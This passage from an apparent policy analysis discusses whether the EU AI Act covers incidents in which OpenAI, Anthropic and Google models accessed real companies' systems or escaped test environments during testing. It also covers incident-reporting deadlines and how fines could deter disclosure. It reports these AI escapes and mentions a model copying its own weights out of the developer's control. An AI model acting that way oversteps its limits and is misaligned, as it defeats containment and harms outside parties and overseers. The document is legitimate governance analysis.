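Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the Commission would penalise developers for preparing poorly for the test, not for running it. The Act's text gives this argument more support, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control and cyber offence, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code, which commits them to managing risks throughout a model's life.

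A court would have to reconcile the two provisions, because applying the duty to assess development risks in full would leave little of a frontier developer's research protected, while excluding everything before release would remove most of that duty for a new model. Some writers already consider the exclusion narrower than companies might hope. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their work on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face may become liable, despite the EU's promise not to interfere with science.

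The facts may settle part of the dispute, because the exclusion applies only before a model reaches the market. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* identifies two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it describes as unreleased. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it much harder to rely on the exclusion for that model.

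Neither company seems to have used the exclusion to avoid answering. Replying to questions is much less trouble for a developer than a public fight over whether it has to, so the Office can get information even where its authority to punish is doubtful. A fine would give the developer a reason to challenge that authority in court.

### What developers have to report

The legal dispute also affects how much the Commission will be told in future. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

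A hack need not do any of these. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models therefore count serious cybersecurity breaches as well, including a model copying its own weights to somewhere outside the developer's control. The Code adds deadlines for the first report, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
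|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then updates the Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The guidelines and the Code are not binding in the way the Act is, so a developer could still argue that a break-in without lasting damage falls outside the legal definition.

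Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Near misses are the obvious gap. If an agent escapes its test environment but an engineer stops it before it reaches anyone else, none of the harms listed in the Act has occurred, although the failure of containment may be just as serious. California's SB 53 has a larger gap because it requires a death or injury before an incident must be reported.

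The duty to report already applied in July 2026, although the Commission could not yet fine companies for ignoring it, so the companies' private notice was less voluntary than it looked. Euractiv described OpenAI as having notified the EU under the AI Act, which would weaken any later claim that the Act did not apply. OpenAI could answer that it had reported as a precaution. But if a court accepted that the Act does not cover testing at all, companies would have no duty to report escapes that happen before release, and the Commission would learn about them only from companies that chose to disclose them.

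### What enforcement may do to candour

The two companies facing possible proceedings both disclosed their incidents in July. A developer that kept a similar incident secret faces no proceedings, so a fine could discourage the industry from reporting. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel's experts told Virkkunen that many incidents may already go unreported.

Suppose a developer discovers an escape that nobody outside the company has noticed. Reporting it carries a 30% chance of a $400 million fine, an expected cost of $120 million, while staying silent carries a 10% chance that the Commission finds out and fines the developer $1 billion, an expected cost of $100 million. The developer therefore has a financial reason to stay silent. If reporting halved the fine, the expected cost of reporting would drop to $60 million and the developer would report. These figures are invented, but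 they show why the Commission has to be much more lenient with a company that reports an escape than with one that hides it.

The AI Act only partly encourages companies to report their own breaches. When national authorities set fines under the Act, they must consider how far a company cooperated and whether it reported the breach itself. The article on fines for general-purpose models doesn't list these factors. It requires the Commission to be proportionate and to take into account commitments made under the Code, which allows leniency but doesn't guarantee it. EU competition law is much clearer, since the first member of a secret cartel to confess can avoid its fine entirely. That works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A lone developer has no accomplices, but its employees could use the Office's whistleblower tool, and a hacked company may discover the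 intruder itself.

Companies that are candid with the AI Office also risk more than EU fines. The US Federal Trade Commission sent both companies legal demands for documents on 14 October, and a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, in a case OpenAI calls meritless. Either company's lawyers would have reason to worry that an admission to the AI Office might be used against it elsewhere. Virkkunen gave companies a smaller reason to hold back when she told reporters that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The principle is sensible, but it rewards developers for describing their models in milder terms.

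Developers have continued to disclose incidents so far. On 18 September, weeks after the first formal requests, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Anthropic disclosed further incidents in October. But no company had paid a fine by then, and a penalty might change companies' behaviour more than a letter did.

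The Commission could reduce the risk by making clear that a fine is for careless containment or a false answer, not for the report that revealed the problem. It could also accept binding promises to improve containment and close the case without a fine. If it does impose a fine, it could state how much the company's early notice reduced the amount, so that other developers could see how much they might save by reporting early.
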